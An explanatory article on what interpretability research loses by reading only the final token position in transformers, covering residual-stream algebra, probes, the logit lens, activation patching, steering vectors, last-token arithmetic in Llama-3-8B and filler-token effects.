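# What Is Lost by Analyzing Only the Final Token Position in Transformers

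## What the final position is and what it contains

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Most such models are decoder-only transformers. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes a vector of numbers for every token. It then assigns a probability to every possible next token. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these vectors represent and how the model uses them. A text of a thousand tokens yields a thousand vectors at every layer, yet many studies examine only the last token's vector. The model predicts the next token from that vector at the last layer, which is a good reason to study it there, but researchers often look at earlier layers, where strictly this reason doesn't apply.

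### From tokens to a prediction

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studies how models retrieve facts. One of its prompts is "Beats Music is owned by", which a model that has learned the fact continues with "Apple". If each word counts as one token (real tokenizers split some words), the prompt has five positions, with "Beats" at position 1 and "by" at position 5.

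The model begins by looking up a fixed vector for each token, its embedding. Every layer then adds something to the vector at each position. One part of the layer, attention, adds information from other positions. The other part, a small network known as an MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running sum as a residual stream, a channel through which layers pass results to later layers. The residual stream at "by" is thus a sequence of vectors, from the embedding to the last layer, and each vector in it is a hidden state. Write h(i, l) for the hidden state at position i after layer l, n for the last position and L for the last layer. Leaving out normalization, the layer equations in Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of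 Transformer-based Language Models*, come to this:

m(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + Attention[h(1, l−1), …, h(i, l−1)]

h(i, l) = m(i, l) + MLP[m(i, l)]

The list inside the attention bracket stops at i because attention is causal, meaning that each position attends only to itself and the positions before it. The hidden state at "Music" is therefore the same whether the text continues with "is owned by" or "has closed".

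Attention runs in several parallel heads per layer. Each head computes three shorter vectors from the hidden state at each position: a query, a key and a value. To update "by", the head takes the dot product of the query at "by" with the key at each of the five positions, turns the five scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the five values. It then applies one more linear map and adds the result to the residual stream at "by". As Geva and colleagues point out, no other part of the model carries information between positions.

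Keys and values at earlier positions stay the same when the text grows, so the model stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. After appending "Apple", the model runs its layers only at position 6, where attention reads the keys and values for positions 1 to 5 from the cache.

Researchers use "final position" for several different tokens in a text like this one. The last prompt token is "by", where the model produces its first new word. In a chat model, the last prompt token is usually a formatting token that the software adds after the user's question. If the model answers "Apple" and a full stop, the last generated token is the full stop, and its hidden states come after the answer instead of before it. A study of the company itself may use the last token of its name, "Music", because that is the first position where the model has access to the whole name. Geva and colleagues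 measured the last token of the name and the last prompt token separately and found different things at each, so a statement about "the last token" is hard to interpret unless it specifies which token.

### The last layer and the layers below it

The last prompt token owes its standing to one equation. The model multiplies the last layer's hidden state at that position by an output matrix W and normalizes the scores into probabilities:

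next-token probabilities = softmax[h(n, L) W]

Nothing else enters. Two prompts with the same h(n, L) get the same prediction, whatever their earlier positions hold.

The model uses this hidden state, h(n, L), only to choose the next token. Attention in layer L takes its keys and values from the states that layer L−1 produced, so no later position reads h(n, L). If the model's fourth new word depends on something computed at "by", the result has to reach that word through keys and values computed from lower layers' states, or through the words chosen in between. The rest of the reply draws on the cache of these keys and values, and training favors storing information there that helps predict later tokens.

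Below the last layer, the equation no longer isolates one position. The prompt "YouTube Music is owned by", which should lead to "Google", differs from the original prompt only at position 1. Right after the embedding step, the vectors at "by" are identical in both prompts, and only the vectors at "Beats" and "YouTube" differ. After the last layer, the vectors at "by" must differ enough to produce "Apple" for one prompt and "Google" for the other. At some layer in between, the final position may already hold the owner's name, or it may hold only the fact that the sentence calls for an owner, while the company's identity is still stored at "Music" and gets moved by attention in a higher layer. The architecture allows both, and only experiments on a particular model can show which one happens.

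*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states that, for any layer l, the next-token distribution is a function of the whole row of hidden states h(1, l), …, h(n, l). Layer l+1 computes its queries, keys and values from that row and from fixed weights, which gives the row after layer l+1. The same step repeats up to layer L, where the output equation uses only h(n, L). Even one layer below the top, the prediction depends on every position that the last attention sublayer can read.

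The same researchers ran a test on SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. They replaced the row of states from the question "What language is spoken in France?" with the row from "What is the capital of Australia?". When they did this at any of the 30 layers, the model answered "Canberra", with exactly the probabilities it gave for the Australia question. A second small model behaved the same way at all 24 of its layers. This result follows necessarily from algebra, so the test checks the code more than the theory, but it makes the role of the row easy to see. Both questions end in a question mark, so if the researchers had replaced only the final position's vector right after the embedding, the new vector would have been identical to the old one, and the model would still have answered the question about France.

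In Gemma 3 4B, 29 of the 34 layers use sliding-window attention, which reads only a recent stretch of text. For those layers, Qasim and colleagues could rebuild the values from the hidden states alone, but to rebuild the keys they also needed each token's place within the window. These layers still depend on many positions, but over a shorter stretch of text.

### How much one hidden state can hold

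*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, has hidden states of 4,096 numbers and 32 layers with 8 key-value heads each. Each head's keys and values are vectors of 128 numbers. The cache holds one key and one value per head and layer for every token, which makes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536 numbers per token, or about 65.5 million for a text of 1,000 tokens. A researcher who saves one hidden state from such a text keeps one number for every 16,000 in the cache.

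These are counts of stored numbers, however, and the model computes all of them from the tokens. Picking one token from Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so 1,000 tokens carry at most 17,000 bits. A single hidden state at 16 bits per number has 65,536 bits, so in principle it could encode the whole text. This holds up to roughly 3,900 tokens, beyond which there are more possible texts than possible vectors.

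*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, any two different prompts yield different hidden states at the last token. The proof covers models with randomly drawn starting weights, ordinary gradient training and a fixed maximum text length. It treats the numbers as exact, so it does not contradict the count of bits. The researchers also compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical in any layer of any model they tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last.

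Even if the final state identifies a text uniquely, there may be no practical way to recover the text from that state alone. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that recovers prompts exactly, but it needs the hidden states at all positions. Starting at position 1, it tries tokens until the computed state matches the observed one, then repeats this at each later position. In GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long. The researchers left efficient recovery from the final state alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which studies another recovery method, also starts from the full matrix of states.

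A difference between two final states doesn't help if it is too small for the model to act on. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved that certain pairs of different texts have final states that grow arbitrarily close as the texts get longer. For example, this happens with a sequence and the same sequence with its last token repeated, provided that the signal about position fades with distance. At 16-bit precision the two states eventually round to the same numbers, and the model must then respond to both texts identically. The group also asked Google's Gemini 1.5 for the last element of a long row of ones that ended in a zero. From about 300 elements on, it began to answer "one". Gemini's internals are closed, so that failure alone could have other causes, but the group also measured the states of Gemma 7B,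 an open model, and saw them converge.

The proofs are compatible. Nikolaou and colleagues show that different inputs almost never produce exactly the same hidden state, and their samples came mostly from ordinary text; Barbero and colleagues built repetitive sequences to bring hidden states close together. For research on hidden states, it matters how much information a given classifier, or the model's own next layer, can extract from a state. Requiring only that the information be present in principle is too weak a standard, because almost any hidden state after the first layer would meet it for almost any fact about the text.

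### Five methods

A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that researchers train on hidden states to predict a property of the text or the model. In the running example, it might predict whether the company belongs to Apple or Google. Such a probe takes one vector, so for a long text the researcher also needs a pooling rule to turn the vectors at many positions into one. The simplest rule is to take the last token's vector.

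The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output matrix to a hidden state from an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers, and lists the next tokens that score highest. nostalgebraist (2020) introduced it in *interpreting GPT* and warned that it shows only part of what a state contains. For example, when GPT-2 had to repeat the word "plasma" from earlier in a sentence, the word reached the top of the list at the last position only in the very last layers.

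Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run of the model with the corresponding state from another run and measures the change in output. For example, one could run "YouTube Music is owned by" and replace the state of "Music" at layer 10 with its state from the Beats prompt. If the answer changes from "Google" to "Apple", the two states differ in information that the model later uses.

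Attention knockout blocks chosen positions from attending to chosen earlier positions, usually in several neighboring layers. Geva and colleagues do this by setting the relevant attention scores to minus infinity, which makes the attention weights zero. If "Apple" becomes much less likely when "by" cannot attend to "Music" in layers 15 to 20, information needed for the prediction moves directly from "Music" to "by" in those layers. If the probability of "Apple" doesn't change, the information may have moved in earlier layers, or through "is" and "owned".

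Steering changes a model's behavior by adding a vector to its hidden states while it runs. For example, subtracting a direction that represents positive sentiment can make the model write negative text.

Both steering and the logit lens rely on the idea that the residual stream is a simple sum. Hewitt's note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the architecture does not guarantee this. Later layers respond nonlinearly to an added vector, which also changes how attention at the altered position takes information from other tokens. The architecture also does not guarantee the linear relation between the middle layers and the last one that the logit lens needs. Whether either method works therefore has to be tested on each model.

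### Decodable, computed and used

Suppose that a probe at "by" predicts the owner correctly from layer 25. The owner is then decodable at that position, meaning that someone can recover it from the hidden state. This doesn't show that the model computed the owner there, or that it uses that copy to produce its answer. The model may have computed the owner at "Music" and moved the result to "by". It may also hold the owner at several positions and use only one of them to produce its answer.

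Researchers have known for some years that a model may not use information that can be decoded from it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts how Elazar and colleagues removed the information that probes had found, measured what the model could still do, and found that a probe's performance was a poor guide to how much the model needed the information. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) gives a clear example in two-layer transformers trained on strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. A probe could recover the nesting depth from the residual stream, yet deleting the directions that encoded depth did not reduce accuracy in the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from the closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage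 points, while blocking a randomly chosen route cut it by 1.4 points.

The paper also reports that the depth and distance directions seemed to help steer attention when queries and keys were altered instead, so "unused" describes the result of the deletion test but not every path through the model. The models are also tiny, and the task depends on retrieving one token, which favors a single well-defined route.

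A position can also affect the answer when probes recover little from it, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the position does not matter. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this in vision transformers that count objects, where tokens are patches of an image. Patching some middle-layer positions flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count well from the object tokens, but patching those tokens changed nothing.

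Interventions can show that a component affects the output without showing what the component does, a distinction that Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They note that when researchers disable attention heads, later parts of the model can partly compensate. A small effect may therefore mean that other parts made up for the loss, and even a large effect does not show what operation the component performed.

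Finding where the model computed something requires following it across positions and layers. Sharma and colleagues did this in the bracket models by corrupting an input and restoring the correct state at the closing bracket, one stage at a time. Restoring it before the second layer's attention repaired no predictions, while restoring it right after repaired all of them. The closing bracket's position therefore ends up with everything the prediction needs, but the decisive part comes from another position in a single attention step. A probe at the closing bracket after that step would find the right answer but wouldn't show that it came from elsewhere.

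## How much research reads the final position, and why

No one appears to have published a systematic count of the studies that read only the final position. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 130 papers for *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*. Representation engineering is a family of methods that locate a concept such as honesty in a model's hidden states and then change those states to alter the model's behavior. The reviewers noted details such as the layer and token at which researchers read the model, which could have supported such a count, but their statistics cover model sizes, sample sizes and publication dates, not token positions. They say that methods reading a single position commonly use the last token, and that other methods average over all tokens.

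### How common the practice is

Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, describe the last token as a common starting point for probing decoder-only models. They cite four earlier studies, on truthfulness, sentiment and the structure of words, and add that such studies sometimes go on to test other pooling rules. In research on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, call reading the last generated token "a widely used heuristic". Neither remark is based on a count of studies. Liao and Shi were justifying their own choice, and Wang and colleagues were proposing a replacement.

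*LLMs Know More Than They Show* by Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) comes closest to a tally, with a list of earlier work that trained probes to detect errors. Its 17 entries cover 15 papers, because two appear twice. Eight of the papers read the last token of a model-generated answer, and five read the last token of an answer or statement that the researchers supplied. Four read the last token of the prompt, before the model has answered, and two of these are also among the eight.

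Orgad and colleagues compiled the list as background to an argument about token choice, so it is not a sample of the field. The list also simplifies. For example, it lists *Representation Engineering* (2023) under the last token of a generated answer, but that paper reads the last token of a prompt template to find concepts such as truthfulness, and every token of the reply to find what it calls functions, such as lying. Elsewhere in their paper, Orgad and colleagues describe the usual practice as reading the last generated token "or taking a mean".

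Papers from 2026 are just as mixed in the positions they use. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) estimates the direction for a concept from the hidden states at the last token of each text, and scores new texts at their last token too, in all its main experiments. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) instead builds its steering vectors from an average over the whole reply. The final position is probably the most common default for probing decoder-only models and a frequent choice for steering vectors, though any percentage would be a guess.

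### Which final position each line of research means

Truthfulness probes use all three tokens listed by Orgad and colleagues, and the choice of token limits what a probe can detect. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Connecticut?" once with "Hartford" and once with "New Haven". The last prompt token comes before either answer, so its hidden state is the same both times, and a probe there must give the right and wrong answers the same score. It can only estimate how likely the model is to answer correctly. The hidden state at the last generated token can reflect the answer, but in a long reply that token may come many words after the answer.

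Probes for other properties usually read the last token of a text that the researchers supply. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), this is the last token of a sentence, generally a punctuation mark. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), "final token" instead means the newest token at each step of generation. The researchers saved that token's hidden states at every step, so they collected states from up to 96 positions.

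Studies of chat models read different tokens of the chat template, the fixed formatting around each turn. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) reads the last token of the prefix that opens the assistant's turn. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compares the token that closes the user's turn, the token that names the assistant's role, and the newline just before the reply. The researchers chose the end-of-turn token for Google's Gemma and the newline for Alibaba's Qwen. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which examines whether models represent the difference between a test and real use, also reads the last token after the template. For one of its six models, Nemotron3-49B, the probe worked there only in the first few layers, so the researchers added an average over all prompt tokens.

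For steering vectors, a standard recipe comes from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They take a multiple-choice question about a behavior such as sycophancy and append either the letter of the answer that shows the behavior or the letter of the opposite answer. With h as the hidden state at the answer letter in one layer, the steering vector is

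v = average over all questions of [h(question + letter showing the behavior) − h(question + opposite letter)]

The position read here is the last token of a supplied answer, or close to it, because the answer letters are in parentheses. The researchers read only this position, but then add v at every position after the user's prompt. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists this method among the most common and uses the same difference-of-means procedure.

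Researchers can miss the token they want even with a method this simple. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), counting back a fixed number of tokens from the end often landed on padding or an end-of-sequence marker, so the researchers switched to the closing parenthesis after the answer letter and located it separately for each model.

Other steering work averages over tokens instead of choosing one position. Like *Behavioral Couplings*, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) averages the hidden states over the tokens of a reply. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) averages because a text's language is evident throughout, whereas the last token is often a punctuation mark, which gives little indication of the language.

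Task vectors and function vectors come from prompts that teach a task by example. Given "hot:cold, old:", a model should continue with the opposite of "old". In the baseline method from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), as described in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024), researchers run many such prompts, save one layer's hidden state at the last token (here the final colon), and average these states into one vector. Adding this vector while the model completes a new prompt pushes the model toward antonyms. In the narrower sense used in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025), a function vector leaves out most of the residual stream and is the sum of the average outputs of 100 selected attention heads, again at the last prompt token.

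Here the final position is where the model is about to give its answer. *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that such work neglects other prompt tokens, some of which strongly affect how well the model performs the task.

The logit lens works at any position, because the model predicts a next token at each one. Researchers who want to see an answer emerge layer by layer plot the lens's output at the last prompt token, because the answer follows it. *LatentLens* (2026) studies how a language model interprets images, so it applies the lens at the tokens that represent parts of an image.

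Text embeddings represent a whole text as one vector, which software can use to find similar texts. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) lets a model continue a prompt for 128 tokens, then compares the state at the last generated token with the mean state across all 128. When someone embeds an existing document, the final position is its last token.

### Research that reads other positions

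Several major lines of interpretability research don't depend on the final position alone. Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn to rebuild hidden states from a large dictionary of features, using only a few features at a time. Researchers usually train them on states from all positions in a large collection of text. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching in which researchers run the model on a corrupted prompt and restore hidden states from the original prompt, one position and one layer at a time. Attribution graphs link features at different positions and layers to show how they contributed to an output. Researchers usually use causal tracing and attribution graphs to explain the model's prediction at the last prompt token, but they look for its causes across the whole prompt.

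Some probes also cover a whole reply. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scores every token and averages the scores, following work on deception probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. *What are Models Thinking about?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes five rules for detecting hallucinations from earlier studies. A detector can combine features from all tokens, or use only the first or only the last. It can also classify each token or each short window of tokens separately, and flag the whole reply if any one looks false.

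### Arguments about the model

The most direct argument for the final position is its link to the output. *Representation Engineering* reads this position by default because models learn by predicting the next token. Its template presents a text and ends with "The amount of truthfulness is", or the same phrase with another concept. To continue, the model has to assess the text's truthfulness, and the state at "is" comes just before the result. In a test on a task about utility, accuracy was high at the last token in the middle and later layers. It was also high at the word "happiness" in the middle layers, so the test supported reading the concept's own token as well.

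*KVComm* (2025), a study of how models can share cached information, removed or kept hidden states at different positions while two Llama models answered exam questions. The last token mattered most in the later layers. This supports reading the last prompt token in those layers, but gives little support for reading the end of a finished answer, where the model may only be about to predict an end-of-sequence marker.

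Researchers who read finished texts therefore tend to rely on a second argument, based on what the last token can access. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) reasons that the last token has attended to everything before it, so its state can serve as a summary of the text. *Monkey Jump* (2026) states a related theorem that later tokens carry more information about the full sequence than earlier ones. This fits Nikolaou and colleagues' result that different prompts almost never share a final state. If the state at position 10 identifies the first ten tokens, the state at position 11 identifies the first eleven.

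*Monkey Jump* also trained probes to recognize which task a text belonged to. In layer 23, probes were 82 to 90 percent accurate at a position near the end and 47 to 57 percent accurate at the first position, which is a weak baseline because it has access to only one token. Pooling over positions was 1 to 3 points more accurate than using the position near the end.

The architecture gives only the last position access to the whole input, but the model may not write a usable summary there. Training rewards predicting the next token, which does not require the full stop at the end of a long report to hold the report's main claims in a form that a simple probe can read.

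### Experimental control

Another reason to read the final position is experimental control. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) studies how a model judges hazards in images, and it reads the last prompt token because that token is the same for every image and comes before any part of the answer. As a check, the researchers also probed the first token of the answer. Accuracy there was already 0.661 at layer 0, where chance was 0.25, because the token itself reveals the answer. At the last prompt token, layer 0 accuracy was at chance, so any above-chance accuracy in later layers had to come from information those layers brought in.

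Panickssery and colleagues use two prompts that end in different letters, so they accept this problem. The hidden states always separated by letter, but they also separated by behavior only from about a third of the way through the layers. Wehner and colleagues point out that researchers who use this format should randomize the order of the options, or the letter becomes a confounder.

### Convenience and precedent

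The other reasons are practical. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* pools activations across tokens because its methods usually need one vector of fixed size per layer. The last token's activation provides one for a text of any length, but so does the mean or maximum across tokens. This is therefore a reason to pool, but not to prefer the last token.

Keeping only the final position also saves storage. At 16 bits per number, one hidden state from Llama 3 8B takes about 8 kilobytes. For 100,000 texts of 1,000 tokens each, one layer's states take up about 0.8 gigabytes at the last token alone and about 820 gigabytes across all positions. The model still has to process the earlier tokens, so keeping only the last state reduces storage and the work of training the probe, but hardly reduces the work of running the model. A running average over positions would save almost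 as much, because it also leaves one vector per text.

Scarce labels are a better reason to use only the last token. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that the last token beat both an average over positions and learned position weights with only 100 labeled examples, though the learned weights did best with 10,000.

Researchers also follow precedent. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) reads the last token, citing its use in *Representation Engineering*. Wehner and colleagues looked for experiments that could settle which position to read, but found only a few, with conflicting results, and rated the question "Unclear".

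## Mental arithmetic at the last token

Mental arithmetic offers the strongest experimental case for reading the final position. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) gave models sums such as "42 + 20 + 15 = " to answer with a single token, without writing out any steps. The final position here is the last prompt token.

A model could solve this sum in stages. At "20" it already has access to 42 and the plus sign, so it could compute 62 there and then add 15 at the last token. Mamidanna and colleagues showed that Meta's Llama-3-8B doesn't need these stages. When they removed most of the communication between tokens, the model still correctly answered almost all the problems it had solved before.

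### Two ways to cut communication

Their first intervention, context-aware mean ablation, removes what a token has learned from other tokens in the early layers. It replaces the hidden state at a position with an average over many prompts that have the same token there but different numbers elsewhere. With w as the number of layers covered, the replacement is

h̃(i, w) = average of h(i, w) over random prompts of the same task with the same token at position i

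For "20" in the example, the researchers would run prompts that begin "7 + 20", "93 + 20", "58 + 20" and so on, and average the states at "20" after layer w. They can ignore what follows "20", because attention is causal. The average still reflects that 20 is the second number of an addition, because all these prompts share that. It no longer reflects the 42, so it can't contain the sum, 62, either. The state at "42" doesn't change, because no other number comes before it.

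The second intervention, attention-based peeking, applies to the layers after that. It works like attention knockout, but closes all routes except a few. Each position q gets a list K(q) of positions it may attend to, and the mask closes the rest:

score(q, k) = −∞ if k is not in K(q)

Each token before the last can attend only to itself and to the marker at the beginning of the text. The last token can attend to every token for a limited number of layers, and after that only to itself and the marker. Every token must be able to attend to the marker because models direct much of their attention to the first token, and performance collapsed when the researchers blocked attention to it.

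### Fifteen layers of waiting and two of transfer

The researchers developed the reduced model on sums of the form A+B+C, with numbers from 0 to 100. The full Llama-3-8B solves 99.4 percent of these. To score the reduced model, they counted only the prompts that the full model answers correctly:

faithfulness = P(reduced model is correct | full model is correct)

They first increased w, the number of layers in which all tokens wait. Faithfulness stayed high until w reached 15 of the model's 32 layers, and collapsed at 16. Next, they stopped the earlier tokens from reading each other in all the remaining layers, which did not reduce faithfulness. Finally, they shortened the period in which the last token can read the others. The 16th and 17th layers were enough (15 and 16 in the paper, which counts from 0). They call the resulting model All-for-One, and its faithfulness is 0.995.

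In this reduced model, no token before the last combines two of the numbers. The last token receives 42, 20 and 15 in two layers and adds them in the remaining layers.

The transfer depends on only a few attention heads. Layers 16 and 17 have 64 heads in total, and the researchers removed these one at a time, always choosing the head whose removal hurt performance least. With five heads left, accuracy was still 95.5 percent. Three of the five each attend mainly to a different one of the three numbers.

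The same reduced model also had a faithfulness of 1.000 on sums phrased in words, using the prompts "The sum of A and B is" and "What is the sum of A and B? Answer:". Results for other operations and models were more mixed. The table gives faithfulness on two-number problems, with the full model's accuracy in parentheses.

| Model | A + B | A − B | A × B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.854 (0.962) | 0.987 (0.899) | 0.710 (0.937) | 0.887 (0.966) |
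| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.771 (0.953) | 0.889 (0.518) | 0.503 (0.737) | 0.779 (0.814) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.620 (0.584) | 0.551 (0.226) | 0.780 (0.131) | 0.490 (0.220) |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.647 (0.559) | 0.506 (0.357) | 0.794 (0.316) | 0.440 (0.313) |

On multiplication, the reduced version of Llama-3.1-8B loses half of the full model's correct answers. Pythia and GPT-J, two older models, needed a different division of layers, with nine waiting layers followed by seven or eight transfer layers. Their high multiplication scores cover only a small and probably easy subset of problems, because the full models solve so few.

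### Where the reduced model fails

The same Llama-3-8B subgraph fails on the prompt "John has A cookies. Jane has B cookies. Together they have". The full model is right 99.8 percent of the time, but the subgraph's faithfulness is 0.005. On a short Python program that assigns two numbers to variables and prints their sum, its faithfulness is 0.001. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that the model needs further components to understand such text, but didn't identify them. They also kept the layer settings they had chosen for A+B+C, so a similar subgraph with a longer transfer period might do better.

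Nor are the earlier tokens idle while they wait. The researchers tried four other ways to remove context from the first 15 layers:

- copying each token's embedding straight to layer 15
- averaging over prompts of random tokens instead of arithmetic problems
- letting each token attend only to itself and the beginning marker
- running each token through the layers on its own, after the marker

All four gave a faithfulness of zero. In the last two, a token's hidden state cannot reflect that the token is part of an addition, so they probably failed because the model needs this general processing at every position. The first two also produce hidden states unlike any the model normally encounters, which alone could break it. Either way, it still holds that nearly all the computation specific to these particular numbers happens at the last token, though not all the computation the model does.

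### What the full model does

If a reduced model gives the right answers, its remaining parts are sufficient, but the parts the researchers removed may also have been active in the full model. Suppose Llama-3-8B computes 62 at "20" and also sends 42, 20 and 15 separately to the last token. Removing the first route would leave the second, and the reduced model would score just as well.

There is some evidence of such a difference. Mamidanna and colleagues blocked the last token in the full model from reading the other tokens, one layer at a time. Blocking layer 16 hurt every task, and blocking layer 17 hurt all but two, which supports their account. But blocking layer 14 also hurt A−B−C. The reduced model moves nothing between tokens at layer 14, yet its faithfulness on that task is 0.995. The full model evidently relies on something at that layer that the reduced model does not need.

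Other checks on the full model support the account of the last token. The same few heads matter most in both models, and the logit lens first shows the answer at about the same depth. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) then tested the full model directly, on sums of two numbers with three-digit results. Copying the last token's hidden state from one prompt to another never transferred the answer up to layer 16, but always did from layer 17 on. Copying the states at all the other positions instead transferred the answer about 99 percent of the time up to layer 16 and almost never after that. Accuracy stayed above 99.9 percent when attention was switched off in layers 18 to 32, but fell to about zero when layer 17 was included.

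Yan counts layers from 1, so his boundary is the second of the two transfer layers in *All for One*. Above it, the full model needs only the last token's state for these sums. Below it, the other positions still hold information the model needs, but the experiment doesn't show whether that information is only the two numbers or already includes part of the result.

### Answer digits at the equals sign

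All these experiments depend on a tokenizer that turns each number into a single token, as Llama 3's does for numbers up to 999. Qwen and Gemma split numbers into digits, and Mamidanna and colleagues left such models to future work. If the answer to "347 + 231 =" is split into three tokens, the model only has to compute the 5 at the equals sign and can compute the 7 and the 8 later.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, tested how this affects the equals sign. They trained small four-layer transformers on three-digit addition in four versions, covering every combination of whole-number and single-digit tokens for the inputs and the answer. They reversed all the numbers so that the units came first and the model never had to anticipate a carry from a later digit. Then they trained linear probes at the equals sign, one for each digit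 of the answer.

In the two versions that answered digit by digit, the probes could read only the units digit, which came first in the answer. Probes for the second digit reached 11 and 12 percent accuracy in the final layer, compared with 10 percent for chance. In the two versions that answered with a whole number, all three digits became readable by the last layer, although in one version the linear probes only partly recovered the units digit. The form of the input made little difference.

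With numbers in their normal order, the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry from the digits after it. Probes could then read more of the rest of the answer. With separate digits as input, their accuracy reached 29 percent for the second digit and 13 percent for the third. With whole numbers, it reached 69 and 56 percent.

Baeumel and colleagues attribute the pattern to training, which at the equals sign rewards only predicting the next token. But training also favors storing information there that helps with later digits, so it could have led the model to compute the whole answer early. Doing so apparently had little benefit, since the model can compute each digit when it has to output it. The models are tiny, and a failed probe doesn't prove that a digit is absent. Even so, a researcher who probes the last prompt token for an answer should first check how many tokens the answer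 takes.

### Filler tokens and repeated problems

If a model does the arithmetic at the last token, extra tokens between the question and the answer should make little difference. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) studied filler tokens, such as a row of dots placed before the answer. Two early chat models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler than without it on common question-answering and mathematics tests. Small transformers could learn to use the dots, but only with special training on a narrow task.

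Filler tokens could help because the model computes hidden states at each added position. The filler text is the same for every question, but its positions can attend to the question, and the last token can attend to them. The added positions let the model do more computation in parallel, but they don't add depth, because each layer uses only the output of the layer below.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that newer models do benefit from both. He gave them arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations and required an immediate answer. He put the numbers from 1 to 100 after the problem in one condition and showed the problem ten times in another.

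| Model | Neither | Filler | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.2% | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |

On 907 fairly easy competition problems, filler up to 300 raised Opus 4.5's score from 45.2 to 51.0 percent, and five copies of the problem raised it to 51.2 percent. The effect goes back at least to Claude 3 Opus, whose score rose from 19.2 to 21.9 percent with repeats. More filler isn't always better. On the arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.5 percent with filler up to 100 but 39.2 percent with filler up to 1,000.

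The prompt said that filler would give the models extra space to process the problem, and this statement alone might have raised their scores. To test this, Greenblatt also gave Opus 4.5 the competition problems with the statement but no filler. It scored 45.8 percent, almost the same as with neither the statement nor the filler, so the tokens themselves mattered.

Repeating the problem may have an advantage over adding filler. Even the first number in the second copy comes after the whole problem, so the model can attend to the rest of the problem while processing that number. This may be why repeats helped some models that gained little from filler, such as GPT-5.2.

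Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined what happens at the filler positions. They used short systems of equations, in which the model has to work out one variable before it can calculate the answer. Filler raised DeepSeek V3 from 31.1 to 61.0 percent and Kimi K2, another open model, from 18.4 to 36.4 percent. (It also helps on two-step factual questions, where it raised Gemini 3 Pro from 46 to 60 percent in Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026).)

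When the prompt had no filler, the logit lens showed DeepSeek V3 working through the equations at the answer position, with the starting values in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. This resembles the final stage described in *All for One*. With 25 filler dots, the same intermediate values appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. When Brauer and colleagues combined the lens's output from all filler positions, the intermediate variable was among the top two numbers in 82 percent of the problems the model solved.

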